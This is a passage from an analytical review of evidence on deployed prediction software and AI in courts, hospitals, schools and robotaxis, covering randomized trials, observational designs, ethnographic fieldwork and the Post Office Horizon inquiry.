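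*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported in its final results that giving judges the score moved their decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among people with a rating of 5 for new offences, 45% received a signature bond with the score and 58% without it. However, 28% of people in the group with the score were accused of new offences, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly either.

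Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The score may not have distinguished well between high-risk and low-risk people, since those with high and low ratings missed court at similar rates. Cash bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even a perfect forecast could have prevented little misconduct, because choosing cash bail over a signature bond would rarely change what people did.

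### Judge alone, judge with score, score alone

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, used the first 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total, to ask which of three arrangements makes the fewest wrong decisions. They count a decision as wrong if the judge gives a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, or sets cash bail for someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind of error in a single case. But random assignment makes it possible to work out the difference between the groups, as the counts first published for this trial show:

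| | Without the score (943 cases) | With the score (948 cases) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offence | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 |
| Signature bond, no new offence | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 |
| Cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% | +0.4 |

The trial assigned cases at random, so about the same share of people in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Judges with the score gave such a bond to 0.7 percentage points more of these people, so they must have set needless bail for 0.7 points fewer. Mistaken releases also fell by 1.1 points, so total errors fell by 1.7 points (the figures are rounded). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, also found no significant improvement.

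The score alone did not decide bail for any defendant in the trial, so the effects of using it that way have to be estimated. In about 9% of the cases where judges did not see the score, the judge set cash bail but the score would have recommended a signature bond, and how the person would have behaved on a signature bond is unknown. The researchers calculated the best and worst possible outcomes for these cases, which gives a range for the effects. Even with this uncertainty, the score alone would have led to more needless bail than the judges' own decisions. It recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges who did not see it set bail in 25%. The recommendations of the language model Llama 3, which was given the same facts, were also harsher than the judges' decisions.

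These comparisons measure the accuracy of decisions, so they count cash bail as correct for anyone who would offend on a signature bond, even if that person would also offend after posting bail. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose considering what would happen under each decision, so that a court could distinguish people whose offences bail would prevent from people it would not affect.

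A newer trial tested the score used in Dane County on 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. It randomized defendants instead of cases, so that a person arrested again stayed in the same group. Utah's judges were harsher than the score recommended. They released 18.3% of defendants without cash bail when they didn't have the score and 23.6% when they did. The published tables imply that about 16% of defendants without the score and 17% with it were arrested again within two years, a gap that chance could explain. In Dane County the score had made judges stricter with people it rated as high-risk, while in Utah it made them more lenient overall, so its effect depended on what judges were doing before they had it.

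### The Turkish triage trial

One trial has reported a very large benefit from AI in emergency triage. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) compared three ways of rating 18,000 adults at a busy hospital in Istanbul over 23 days in 2024. Nurses used Infermedica, a commercial AI system, for a third of the patients, the Emergency Severity Index for another third and the Manchester scale for the rest. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester scale (odds ratio 0.39, confidence interval 0.32 to 0.47).

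The number of deaths this result requires is hard to believe. With 6,000 patients in each group, an interval that narrow implies roughly 150 deaths in the Infermedica group and 370 in the Manchester group. About 6% of the Manchester group would then have died in the emergency department, even though Boğa had excluded everyone who arrived unstable or needed immediate lifesaving treatment. The Californian study of nurse triage included the sickest patients, and its definition of critical illness covered far more than death, yet only 3% of its adult patients were critically ill.

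It is also unclear whether patients were randomly assigned to groups. The abstract describes them as randomized, but according to the methods section, a computer randomly selected patients from the eligible visits and then "allocated" them while controlling for age and sex. Random selection makes a sample representative, but making the groups comparable requires random assignment. Boğa also excluded patients who returned during the study or moved to another hospital after stabilization. How staff triaged a patient can affect both outcomes, so excluding these patients can make initially similar groups different.

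The statistical adjustment is another problem, because Boğa's models control for the triage category, which the three systems themselves assign. If one system puts more mildly ill people in its urgent category, its urgent patients will die less often than another system's, even if the system prevents no deaths.

Even with flawless random assignment, all three groups would still have shared a queue for the same doctors. If Infermedica tended to give higher ratings, deaths could fall in its group and rise in the others without any change in the total. A trial that assigned whole days or whole hospitals to one system would avoid this problem.

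The trial's design does not support so large an effect. Boğa acknowledges that the study could not firmly establish cause and effect. The Californian evidence also suggests caution, since undertriage there delayed most orders by only minutes. The trial is a reason to run a better one, in which the first thing to check would be the number of deaths in each group.

### Trials of software that keeps changing

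Developers object that trials are too slow for software that changes every few months. The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o, and its results appeared in June 2026, when much stronger models were available. Agweyu and colleagues accept the point and call their findings a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

However, the trial itself was fairly quick. Enrolment took 12 weeks and follow-up another two. The remaining 11 months went to analysis, peer review and publication, and researchers can shorten that wait by releasing results earlier. In Dane County, the outcomes themselves took longer to measure because the researchers followed people for two years.

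A staged rollout can save time because it uses a delay that would occur anyway. An institution that can't give software to everyone at once can randomly choose who gets it first, as Penda did in its first study. That study took 11 weeks. In a stepped version, clinics switch on the tool one after another in random order until all have it. The analysis then has to separate the tool's effect from other changes over those months, such as a malaria season.

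Adaptive trials change as results come in, under rules that the researchers set in advance. They can drop a version of the software that does badly and add a new one without spending months setting up another trial. Each version needs a comparison with patients enrolled at the same time, since the mix of illnesses may shift. An adaptive design doesn't reduce the number of patients needed to detect a small effect. At the Kenyan trial's pace of about 800 patients a week, enrolling 32,000 would take 40 weeks. Penda's clinics had about 52,000 eligible visits during the 11 weeks of the first study, so routine care could supply 32,000 in seven weeks if staff could find out what happened to the patients.

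Some findings also carry over to a new version. The expert panel considered 92% of GPT-4o's red alerts safe and appropriate, so a better model can't gain much by giving fewer bad ones, but it might gain more by flagging problems that GPT-4o missed. In three of the safety incidents that Penda reviewed during the first study, the tool had failed to suggest a safer course. If clinicians still fully followed only a fifth of its red alerts, however, much of that gain would be lost. How clinicians respond and how quickly patients recover are characteristics of the clinic and may change more slowly than the software.

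A hospital could run a new version in the background, as in Penda's silent mode, and compare its alerts with the old version's on the same visits. If the alerts almost always match, the earlier trial probably still applies. The hospital needs a new trial if the new version raises many different alerts, if clinicians follow its alerts more often, or if it starts to order tests on its own.

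## Before-and-after studies and natural experiments

Most institutions that buy software turn it on for everyone at once, or wherever a manager decides. Researchers who want to know its effects must then find a comparison in the records, and they mostly use one of three methods.

A before-and-after comparison subtracts the average outcome before the software arrived from the average outcome afterwards. It assumes that nothing else affecting the outcome changed in the meantime. Difference-in-differences takes that change and subtracts the change over the same months at places without the software. It assumes that both sets of places would otherwise have changed by the same amount, even if they started from different levels. Regression discontinuity compares people who score just on the side of a cut-off that triggers an alert or label with people who score just on the other side. It assumes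 that the two groups are otherwise alike, so any jump in outcomes at the cut-off comes from the alert or label.

The last two methods work best in a natural experiment, where an accident of timing or an arbitrary rule decides who gets the software, much as a coin toss would in a trial.

### TriageGO in three emergency departments

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor, Chmura and colleagues, 2025) compared care before and after three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States introduced TriageGO. The study covered 174,648 visits in the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department switched the tool on. The table uses counts from Levin and colleagues, who reused the data for their economic analysis. The shares for levels 1 and 2 and for patients who left are calculated from those counts.

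| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |
| Rated level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| Rated level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Rated level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |
| Left before staff decided whether to admit them | 2.3% | 2.2% |

*What if AI ran ER triage?* (JikGuard, 2025), a reposted news article about the study, reports that nurses rated a smaller share of patients as urgent but caught more of those who later died in hospital or went to intensive care. Patients in the urgent levels also reached critical care more than two hours sooner. Catching more of the right patients while flagging fewer overall is a sign of better discrimination, because a change of threshold alone would have moved both numbers in the same direction. However, the rating can influence the later events used to measure its accuracy. If a doctor is readier to send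 a patient to intensive care because the nurse chose level 2, measured detection goes up even though nobody has judged the illness any better.

Much else changed in American hospitals between May 2021 and April 2023, when the three departments started using the tool. Waves of COVID-19 came and went, patients who had stayed away in 2020 returned, and hospitals short of nurses hired temporary ones. The seasons also differed, because the 180 days before a start date and the 180 days after it fall in opposite halves of the year. For a department that started in mid-May 2021, the study would compare a winter and spring with a summer and autumn. After adjusting for the differences they could measure, Levin and colleagues attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes saved to the tool, but they concede that unmeasured differences may still account for some of the 15.6.

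Some evidence suggests that the tool had an effect. Emergency departments usually slow down when they get busier, but these sped up while visits rose by more than 9%. A change of season also seems unlikely to raise the share of low-urgency ratings by almost half, whereas the tool could do so directly because it shows the nurse a recommended level. When more patients are rated level 4 or 5, more can go to the fast-track area, which shortens the typical stay.

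It also creates more chances to underrate a patient. The study did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so it can't show whether any whom nurses moved down to level 4 came back sicker. All of its main results are process measures. The departments started using the tool at different times, so the study could have compared those already using it with those still waiting. That would have been a better design, but still unreliable with only three departments.

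Some of the researchers also have a financial interest in the tool. Johns Hopkins University licensed it to Radiometer, a subsidiary of the Danaher Corporation. Jeremiah Hinson, who co-wrote the clinical study, is entitled to royalties and works for another Danaher company, and Taylor reports research funding from a third. These ties matter more in a before-and-after study than in a trial with a fixed plan, because the analysts have more choice about which months to compare and what to adjust for.

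Nurses who usually agreed with TriageGO rated patients better than the tool did alone, and nurses who usually disagreed did worse than the tool. Taylor and colleagues warn that the first group may simply have had more clinical skill, so the result does not show that agreeing with the tool makes nurses better.

### Sepsis alerts and rapid-response calls

The best-known result for a hospital alert comes from a comparison of the same kind. The Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins and sold by Bayesian Health, scans patients' records for signs of sepsis and prompts a clinician to evaluate each alert. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied it at five hospitals. Their main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment, deaths were 18.7% lower among patients whose alert a clinician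 confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

Every one of these patients had the alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones and not hospitals that use TREWS with hospitals that don't. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* explains why even the narrower comparison shows only an association. Alerts may go unanswered when a care team is small or overwhelmed, and patients of an overwhelmed team may die more often with or without an alert. In this invented example, a quick confirmation has no effect at all:

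| | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed in time |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet shifts | 96 deaths in 800 patients (12%) | 24 in 200 (12%) |
| Busy shifts | 72 in 400 (18%) | 108 in 600 (18%) |
| All shifts | 168 in 1,200 (14.0%) | 132 in 800 (16.5%) |

Deaths are still 15% lower in the first column. Adams told Freethink that the team had tried to control for as many such factors as possible, but it is hard to tell from a patient's record how stretched the ward was at that hour. The bias could also be in the opposite direction if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look sickest.

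Some later accounts omit that caution. The clinical reference service epocrates reports earlier detection of sepsis with "a corresponding 18% reduction in sepsis mortality", and MedCity News (2026) says Bayesian's research showed lower mortality. Meanwhile, Cleveland Clinic (2025) has announced a wider rollout of the software, which thirteen of its hospitals already had.

A 2026 study at least includes patients from before the alerts began. The Epic Deterioration Index, made by the company whose sepsis alert performed poorly in Michigan, estimates every 15 minutes whether a hospital patient is about to get much worse. RWJBarnabas Health, an American hospital group, set it to notify rapid-response teams automatically when a patient reached the highest risk category. These teams bring critical-care staff to patients on ordinary wards. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers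 Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* covers 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. The share who died in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the share of stays with a rapid-response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The raw death rates imply a 24% fall in the odds of death, but the researchers' adjusted figure is 18%, so the later patients were probably at somewhat lower risk to begin with. The definition of "high-risk" could hide a further difference between the groups. Pennic (2026) reports in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* that patients counted only if their score went above 60. The score draws partly on vital signs and nurses' assessments. If staff training led nurses to check patients more often, some milder cases that would previously have gone unnoticed would have crossed 60.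 The death rate in the high-risk group would then fall even if just as many people died. Counting deaths among all patients in the 11 hospitals would avoid this problem.

Stephen O'Mahony, one of the study's senior authors, says that "the mortality benefit was not produced by an algorithm" but by the partnership around it. The researchers credit a package of staff education, greater awareness, alerts and automatic calls. This isn't a problem if the question is the package's net effect, but a hospital that installs only the alert shouldn't expect the same result.

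*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) studied the same index using regression discontinuity, which allowed it to compare patients treated in the same months. At Stanford University Hospital, as The Hospitalist explains, a score of 65 out of 100 triggered an alert. Nurses and doctors then followed a shared procedure. Of 9,938 patients on four wards, 963 entered the main analysis around the cut-off. The alert reduced the share of patients whose care was escalated by 10.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The patients' measured characteristics did not change abruptly at the cut-off, which supports the comparison. The estimate applies to patients with scores near 65, and someone with a score of 90 might benefit more or not at all.

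At Stanford, an "escalation" meant a rapid-response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. A rapid-response call therefore counted as a bad outcome there, while the RWJBarnabas system was meant to increase these calls. Both choices are defensible, but neither measures health. If an early alert leads ward doctors to treat a patient themselves instead of calling the team, the Stanford measure improves whether or not the patient gets better.

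### Detection software in mammography

American radiologists widely adopted computer-aided detection software for mammograms before anyone knew what effect it had in practice. The FDA approved the first such system in 1998. The software marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to look at again, and in tests on old films it marked many cancers that radiologists had missed. Medicare began to pay extra for its use, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on about three quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

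Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which had started using computer-aided detection software. Specificity at those seven fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so radiologists called back about 30 more of every 1,000 healthy women. Biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but chance could explain that gain.

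Results might have improved as radiologists got used to the software's marks and clinics moved from film to digital images. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, therefore examined 625,625 later digital mammograms from a national registry. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without the software, and sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it. Because clinics that bought the software might have employed better or worse radiologists than clinics that didn't, the researchers also compared each of 107 radiologists' readings with and without it. The radiologists tended to miss more cancers when they used it.

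Both studies measured the accuracy of radiologists using the software on ordinary patients. They didn't measure deaths, but their findings were enough to reject the software, because software meant to save lives by finding more cancers can't do so if its users find no more of them. The same check would have cost little in 1999, when most clinics had yet to buy the software. The programs in the Swedish screening trial use much newer methods, so the old result doesn't apply to them.

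### Risk scores in Kentucky's courts

Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, used records of more than a million criminal cases to study a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Judges markedly changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. More defendants then missed court or committed new offences. Stevenson found that the score had no effect on racial gaps in detention after accounting for different trends across the state.

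The effects also wore off over the following years as judges returned to their old habits. A trial that ended in 2012 would have recorded a change that had mostly disappeared a few years later. The abrupt change in 2011 is good evidence that the law affected bail, although the same law reduced some drug penalties, which may have changed who came before the judges. The slow decline is harder to attribute to any one cause.

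*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites later work by Cowgill and Stevenson that offers a possible reason for such results. The final decision-makers may ignore a score altogether if it reflects preferences they don't share. A technically better score would then change nothing, because the disagreement is about how much risk a court should accept.

### Wisconsin's school warning system

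From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department used a model to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. It labelled pupils as low, moderate or high risk and advised schools to help the high-risk group first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions with what happened to about 215,000 pupils. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

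The labels were informative, and the researchers also tested whether they helped anyone. Pupils got the high-risk label if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 3 percentage points, was below 78.5%, so the effective cut-off was about 75.5%. A pupil at 75.4% and one at 75.6% are practically alike, but only the first got the high-risk label. The researchers took pupils within one percentage point of the cut-off, fitted a straight line to the graduation rates on each side, and measured the gap between the two lines at the cut-off.

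By this estimate, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a 2.0-point decrease to an 11.6-point increase. Being labelled moderate risk instead of low risk raised it by 2.2 points, with an interval from a 2.7-point decrease to a 7.1-point increase. An effect of 4.8 points would be large, because about 7,000 pupils in each year group get the high-risk label. If the effect held for all of them, some 340 more would graduate on time, with a confidence interval from about 140 fewer to 830 more. Even with nearly a decade of statewide data, only 1,888 pupils were close enough to the cut-off for the main estimate.

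Even a firmer positive result would not have established the net effect. If a school counsellor has a fixed number of hours, time for a pupil just inside the high-risk group may be taken from a pupil just outside it. The comparison at the cut-off would add the second pupil's loss to the first pupil's gain and count both as a benefit. The Stanford estimate has the same weakness if alerts draw doctors away from patients just below the cut-off of 65.

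It is also unclear what schools did in response to the label. The department set no rules for acting on a score, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, and nobody systematically recorded which pupils got help or what kind. Perdomo and colleagues summarize randomized trials of similar systems elsewhere, which had not been encouraging either. One trial in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year and no effect on the other outcomes it measured.

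Perdomo and colleagues argue that individual scores were hardly necessary. Wisconsin's school districts are so segregated that adding pupils' own test scores and attendance to a model that already included their school and district improved its predictions only slightly. Five schools accounted for a tenth of all the state's dropouts. Directing help to the worst-off schools would have reached pupils who were at least as suitable for it, at less cost. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would be "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes." The argument assumes that help works about equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. If some kinds of help suit only particular pupils, information about individuals would be more useful. The researchers also warn against applying their conclusion to places with a different social geography, such as New York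 City.

### Waymo's crash record

The public already judges Waymo's driverless cars by outcomes, which is rare for software. According to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

Waymo has to report its crashes to the federal safety regulator, so its own crash count is fairly reliable. The human crash rate it is compared with is an estimate. In their published method, Waymo's researchers divide police-reported crashes in the same cities by the estimated miles that people drive there. They then add an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. The allowance raises the estimated human rate, and other researchers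 could reasonably choose a smaller one. But Waymo had 18 injury crashes for every 100 expected of human drivers, so even if the true human rate were half the estimate, Waymo would still have had 64% fewer.

Deaths are much rarer than injuries. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so one would expect only about three in 270 million miles, which is too few for a useful comparison.

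The estimate also depends on what the ride replaces. The human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or very young. If a passenger would otherwise have driven home drunk, a robotaxi prevents more harm than we would estimate from that average, but if the passenger would have taken a bus, it may prevent none. A crash rate per mile also leaves out the extra traffic from empty robotaxis and the delay when a stationary robotaxi blocks a fire engine.

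Crash figures don't count dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted, so these events would not change the 82%. They still matter, because a car that enters a closed lane may encounter road workers the next time. An average over all roads also can't show how safe the cars are on freeways, where Waymo began carrying the public only in November 2025. A regulator that waited for a reliable comparison of freeway injuries could act only after enough people had been injured to make one.

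### Monitoring after deployment

A crash happens at once and is usually reported, but a patient whom a nurse rated too low may get worse days later in another hospital, and a pupil's graduation comes years after the warning. Institutions therefore tend to monitor whether the software's predictions still come true, because they can see that quickly.

But falling accuracy can be a sign of success, as in the earlier example of the drug that prevents heart attacks. Wisconsin's scores had an AUC of 0.80 in use, below the 0.86 forecast in earlier work. Perdomo and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they point out that a high-risk label should be a "self-negating prophecy", since its purpose is to get the pupil enough help to graduate.

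The graduation rates of the three risk groups allow a rough estimate of how much of the fall in AUC could be due to the label helping pupils graduate. If the label raised graduation by 4.8 points for everyone in the high-risk group, the labels' AUC would be about 0.02 lower than if the label had no effect. With an increase of 11.6 points, the top of the confidence interval, it would be about 0.04 lower. The label's success therefore probably doesn't explain the whole fall of 0.06, and some of it may come from changes in the pupils or from an optimistic forecast.

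Accuracy becomes easier to interpret alongside two other measures, namely whether staff act on the output and what happens to everyone affected:

| Accuracy | Staff response | Outcomes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | They act on it | Improve | Their help prevents the predicted events |
| Falls | They ignore it | No change | The people or the data have changed |
| Steady | They act on it | No change | The help doesn't work, or people were getting it anyway |
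| Steady | They ignore it | No change | The advice isn't reaching a decision |
| Rises | They act on it | Get worse | The software makes its own predictions come true |

The outcomes have to include those of people the software did not flag. They also need a comparison, since deaths rise every winter whatever software a hospital uses. Staff response is the easiest of the three to record. Wisconsin left it out, so after a decade nobody could say whether the help had not worked or had never been given.

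To measure an alert's accuracy separately from its effects, a hospital needs some patients whose care the alert could not have changed. It can calculate scores silently on wards that don't yet have the alert, or hold back a small random share of alerts. Holding back alerts is easy to justify while nobody knows whether they help, but much harder once that is known. If the cut-off is fixed, the hospital can also use patients just below it, who get no alert anyway. It can repeat the Stanford comparison every year at almost no cost, as long as it stores every score, including those that triggered no alert, and records each change to the cut-off.

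## Fieldwork and public inquiries

Wisconsin's records could not show what schools did with a high-risk label, but a researcher could have found out by spending a term observing a few of the schools. Sociologists and ethnographers study work this way. They sit in on shifts for weeks or months, write down what people do and interview them about why. They also follow individual decisions through an organization. With a triage tool, for instance, an observer might stay with one patient from the nurse's screen to the hospital bed and note who changed, questioned or ignored the rating. Afterwards, the researchers compare notes from different people and sites, look for patterns, and check what people told them against what they saw.

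A trial measures the outcomes its planners thought of. An observer may find a harm nobody had thought of, or discover that a tool works only because people do unrecorded work to support it. Observation can also explain a result. The Kenyan trial showed that clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts, but to learn why, someone has to watch them work or ask them.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

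Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness if it isn't caught early. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes for it every year. According to the 2020 *MIT Technology Review* article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the process could take up to ten weeks. Google's software detected the disease with more than 90% accuracy and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

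*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when 11 clinics used the system for eye screening. The researchers, most of whom worked for Google, visited the clinics regularly over eight months to watch screenings and interview nurses.

Blur or shadow can hide signs of disease, so to protect accuracy, the software rejected photographs below a set quality. Retinal photographs come out best in a dark room, where the pupil opens wide, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that nurses could darken. Nurses were also photographing dozens of patients an hour. In the first six months, the software rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%.

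Under the study's original rules, a patient with an ungradable photograph had to see a specialist at another site on another day. Nurses who thought the eye was healthy found this frustrating, and some spent time retaking or editing the picture. Because the specialist visit could mean a long journey and a day off work, some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study. An accuracy study would not include those patients, so its results could not show that the system had failed them.

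The software also ran on remote computers, so the clinic had to upload each photograph over its internet connection. A nurse said that on one slow day patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., and "for the first two hours we could only screen ..."

The researchers saw these problems while the study was still running, so they could respond to them. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that eye specialists began to review each ungradable photograph alongside the patient's medical records, so that patients travelled only if they needed to. The fieldwork also found possible benefits that an accuracy test would not measure. Some doctors dismissed nurses' readings of the photographs ("They don't believe us," one nurse told Beede and colleagues), and nurses hoped the software's results would support their readings.

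The accuracy results came out two years later. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) tested the software on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. It caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work, and had about the same specificity. It did this in a health service where a bright room or a weak connection could stop it from working. In the study, 31.5% of patients were referred because of suspected disease, ungradable photographs or poor eyesight. The results don't show how many of them reached a hospital or kept their sight. Google Research has since counted more than a million screenings with the model, but that count measures use rather than benefit to patients.

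### The nurses behind Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina began using a sepsis alert called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in 2018. Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied its introduction for *Repairing Innovation* (2020). A nurse on the rapid-response team watched a list of patients on a tablet, checked the record of anyone the software rated high-risk, and telephoned the emergency doctor in charge. The hospital used phone calls instead of pop-up alerts because doctors tend to ignore pop-ups.

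The phone call was the hard part. The nurse worked in another part of the hospital, usually had not seen the patient, and could not explain the score because the model gave no reasons. Nurses also do not normally tell doctors what to diagnose. The nurses worked out for themselves when to ring a busy doctor, what to look up beforehand, and how to word a warning so that the doctor would not take it as criticism. Elish and Watkins use the term "repair work" for what people do to mend an established way of working after new software disrupts it. The hospital had not planned for most of this work.

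As with the alerts at RWJBarnabas, any fall in deaths at Duke would be due to the whole package, including the nurses' phone calls. Those calls also take nurses away from other patients. Elish and Watkins did not try to measure either effect, so their work can't show whether the arrangement did more good than harm.

### Radiologists who heed AI and radiologists who don't

The experiments with radiologists reported average effects, but Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, found large differences between departments of a single American hospital. They observed radiologists in three departments who used AI to look for breast cancer, look for lung cancer, and judge the age of children's bones. In all three, the software's result often differed from the radiologist's first reading with no reason given, which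 left radiologists less certain.

Only the lung radiologists consistently took the software's results into account. They went back to the scan and tried to relate its findings to what they knew, until they could accept or reject them. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the results had little influence on their final judgments. A hospital could truthfully say that a human reviewed every AI result in all three departments, but the review was quite different in the lung department. The researchers did not test whose diagnoses were right, so the lung radiologists may have spent extra effort for little gain.

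For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), the same three researchers followed hospital managers who were trying out five AI tools. All five had high accuracy scores, but none met the managers' expectations in practice. The managers began to doubt the labels used to measure accuracy. Qualified experts had supplied these labels, but they recorded only the experts' conclusions, not how experts deal with uncertainty in their daily work, for instance by looking at earlier scans.

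### Language models in an office

Fieldwork on language models is more recent. For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months studying an American technology company with about 200 employees. The company paid for AI tools but did not require anyone to use them. Employees worked faster, took on more kinds of task, and let work spread into their breaks and evenings, often without anyone asking them to. For example, product managers and designers began writing code, and engineers had to check and correct code their colleagues had produced with AI.

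An experiment that timed a designer on a coding task would record a gain, because the designer could not have done the task before, but it would miss the hour the engineer spent checking. Observers are good at finding this kind of extra work. However, the observational study covers one firm and has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the company as a whole gained or lost. Engineers may also need to correct less as the models improve.

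### Five traps

*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues (2019), describes five mistakes, or "traps", that people make when they treat software as separate from its surroundings. The paper addresses computer scientists trying to make machine learning fair, but the same mistakes can spoil an evaluation of software's effects.

| Trap | The mistake | An example |
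|---|---|---|
| Framing | Leaving out part of the system that produces the result | Testing an eye-screening model but not the clinic's lighting |
| Portability | Assuming that software built for one setting will suit another | Using a sepsis model in a hospital that records data differently |
| Formalism | Reducing a contested idea such as fairness to a formula | Equalizing error rates but giving people no way to contest a score |
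| Ripple effect | Ignoring how the software changes the behaviour and values around it | Giving designers AI and overlooking the engineers who check their code |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best answer involves technology | Scoring individual pupils when helping the worst-off schools would do as well |

The framing trap matters in triage because the nurse, not the tool, makes the final rating. In an invented example, nurses working without a tool underrate 40 of every 100 critically ill patients in each of two groups. A tool catches 20 of those 40 in each group, so a test of the software finds it equally accurate for both. But nurses accept 18 of the 20 warnings in the first group and only 14 in the second, perhaps because patients in the second group speak through an interpreter and their complaints are harder to assess. Nurses now underrate 22 patients in the first group and 26 in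 the second. Both groups are better off, but there is a new gap between them that testing the tool alone would not reveal.

The ripple effect trap concerns changes that take time. Penda's managers told clinicians how they ranked against their peers, and the clinicians' responses to Penda's alerts improved. Suppose an emergency department similarly published how often each nurse overruled the triage tool. Nurses would then have a reason to accept ratings they doubted. New nurses would get less practice at rating patients unaided, and if the software failed, they might do worse than the department's nurses did before it bought the tool. A test before launch can't detect these changes because they happen only after nurses start using the tool.

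The traps are a useful list of places to look for problems, but they do not predict which problem will occur in a particular hospital or how much harm it will do.

### The Post Office Horizon Inquiry

Like fieldwork, public inquiries reconstruct what people did and why, but they can also compel witnesses to testify and organizations to hand over documents. Two inquiries have traced in detail how software errors harmed large numbers of people. Neither system used AI; one kept accounts and the other did simple arithmetic.

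Britain's state-owned Post Office runs many of its branches through self-employed sub-postmasters. In 1999 it began to install Horizon, a system from the Japanese company Fujitsu that recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should hold. Bugs sometimes made money appear to be missing. In a case in the Scottish town of Dalmellington that came to light in 2015, a screen did not respond properly and the user pressed "enter" several times. Horizon recorded a transfer of £8,000 four times, which created a false shortfall of £24,000.

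That was the technical error. Several rules and practices turned such errors into bankruptcies and convictions:

- The Post Office treated sub-postmasters as liable under their contracts for shortfalls, and many paid from their own savings.
- It investigated suspected thefts itself and brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales, although it was also the supposed victim.
- Courts there presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the evidence of bugs was in records that the sub-postmasters could not see.

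Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, led the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry and published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. According to the report, courts convicted about 1,000 people on the basis of Horizon data, and about 10,000 people are eligible for compensation. At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result, and at least 59 considered suicide. Williams concluded that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors, while the organization maintained "the fiction that its data was always accurate."

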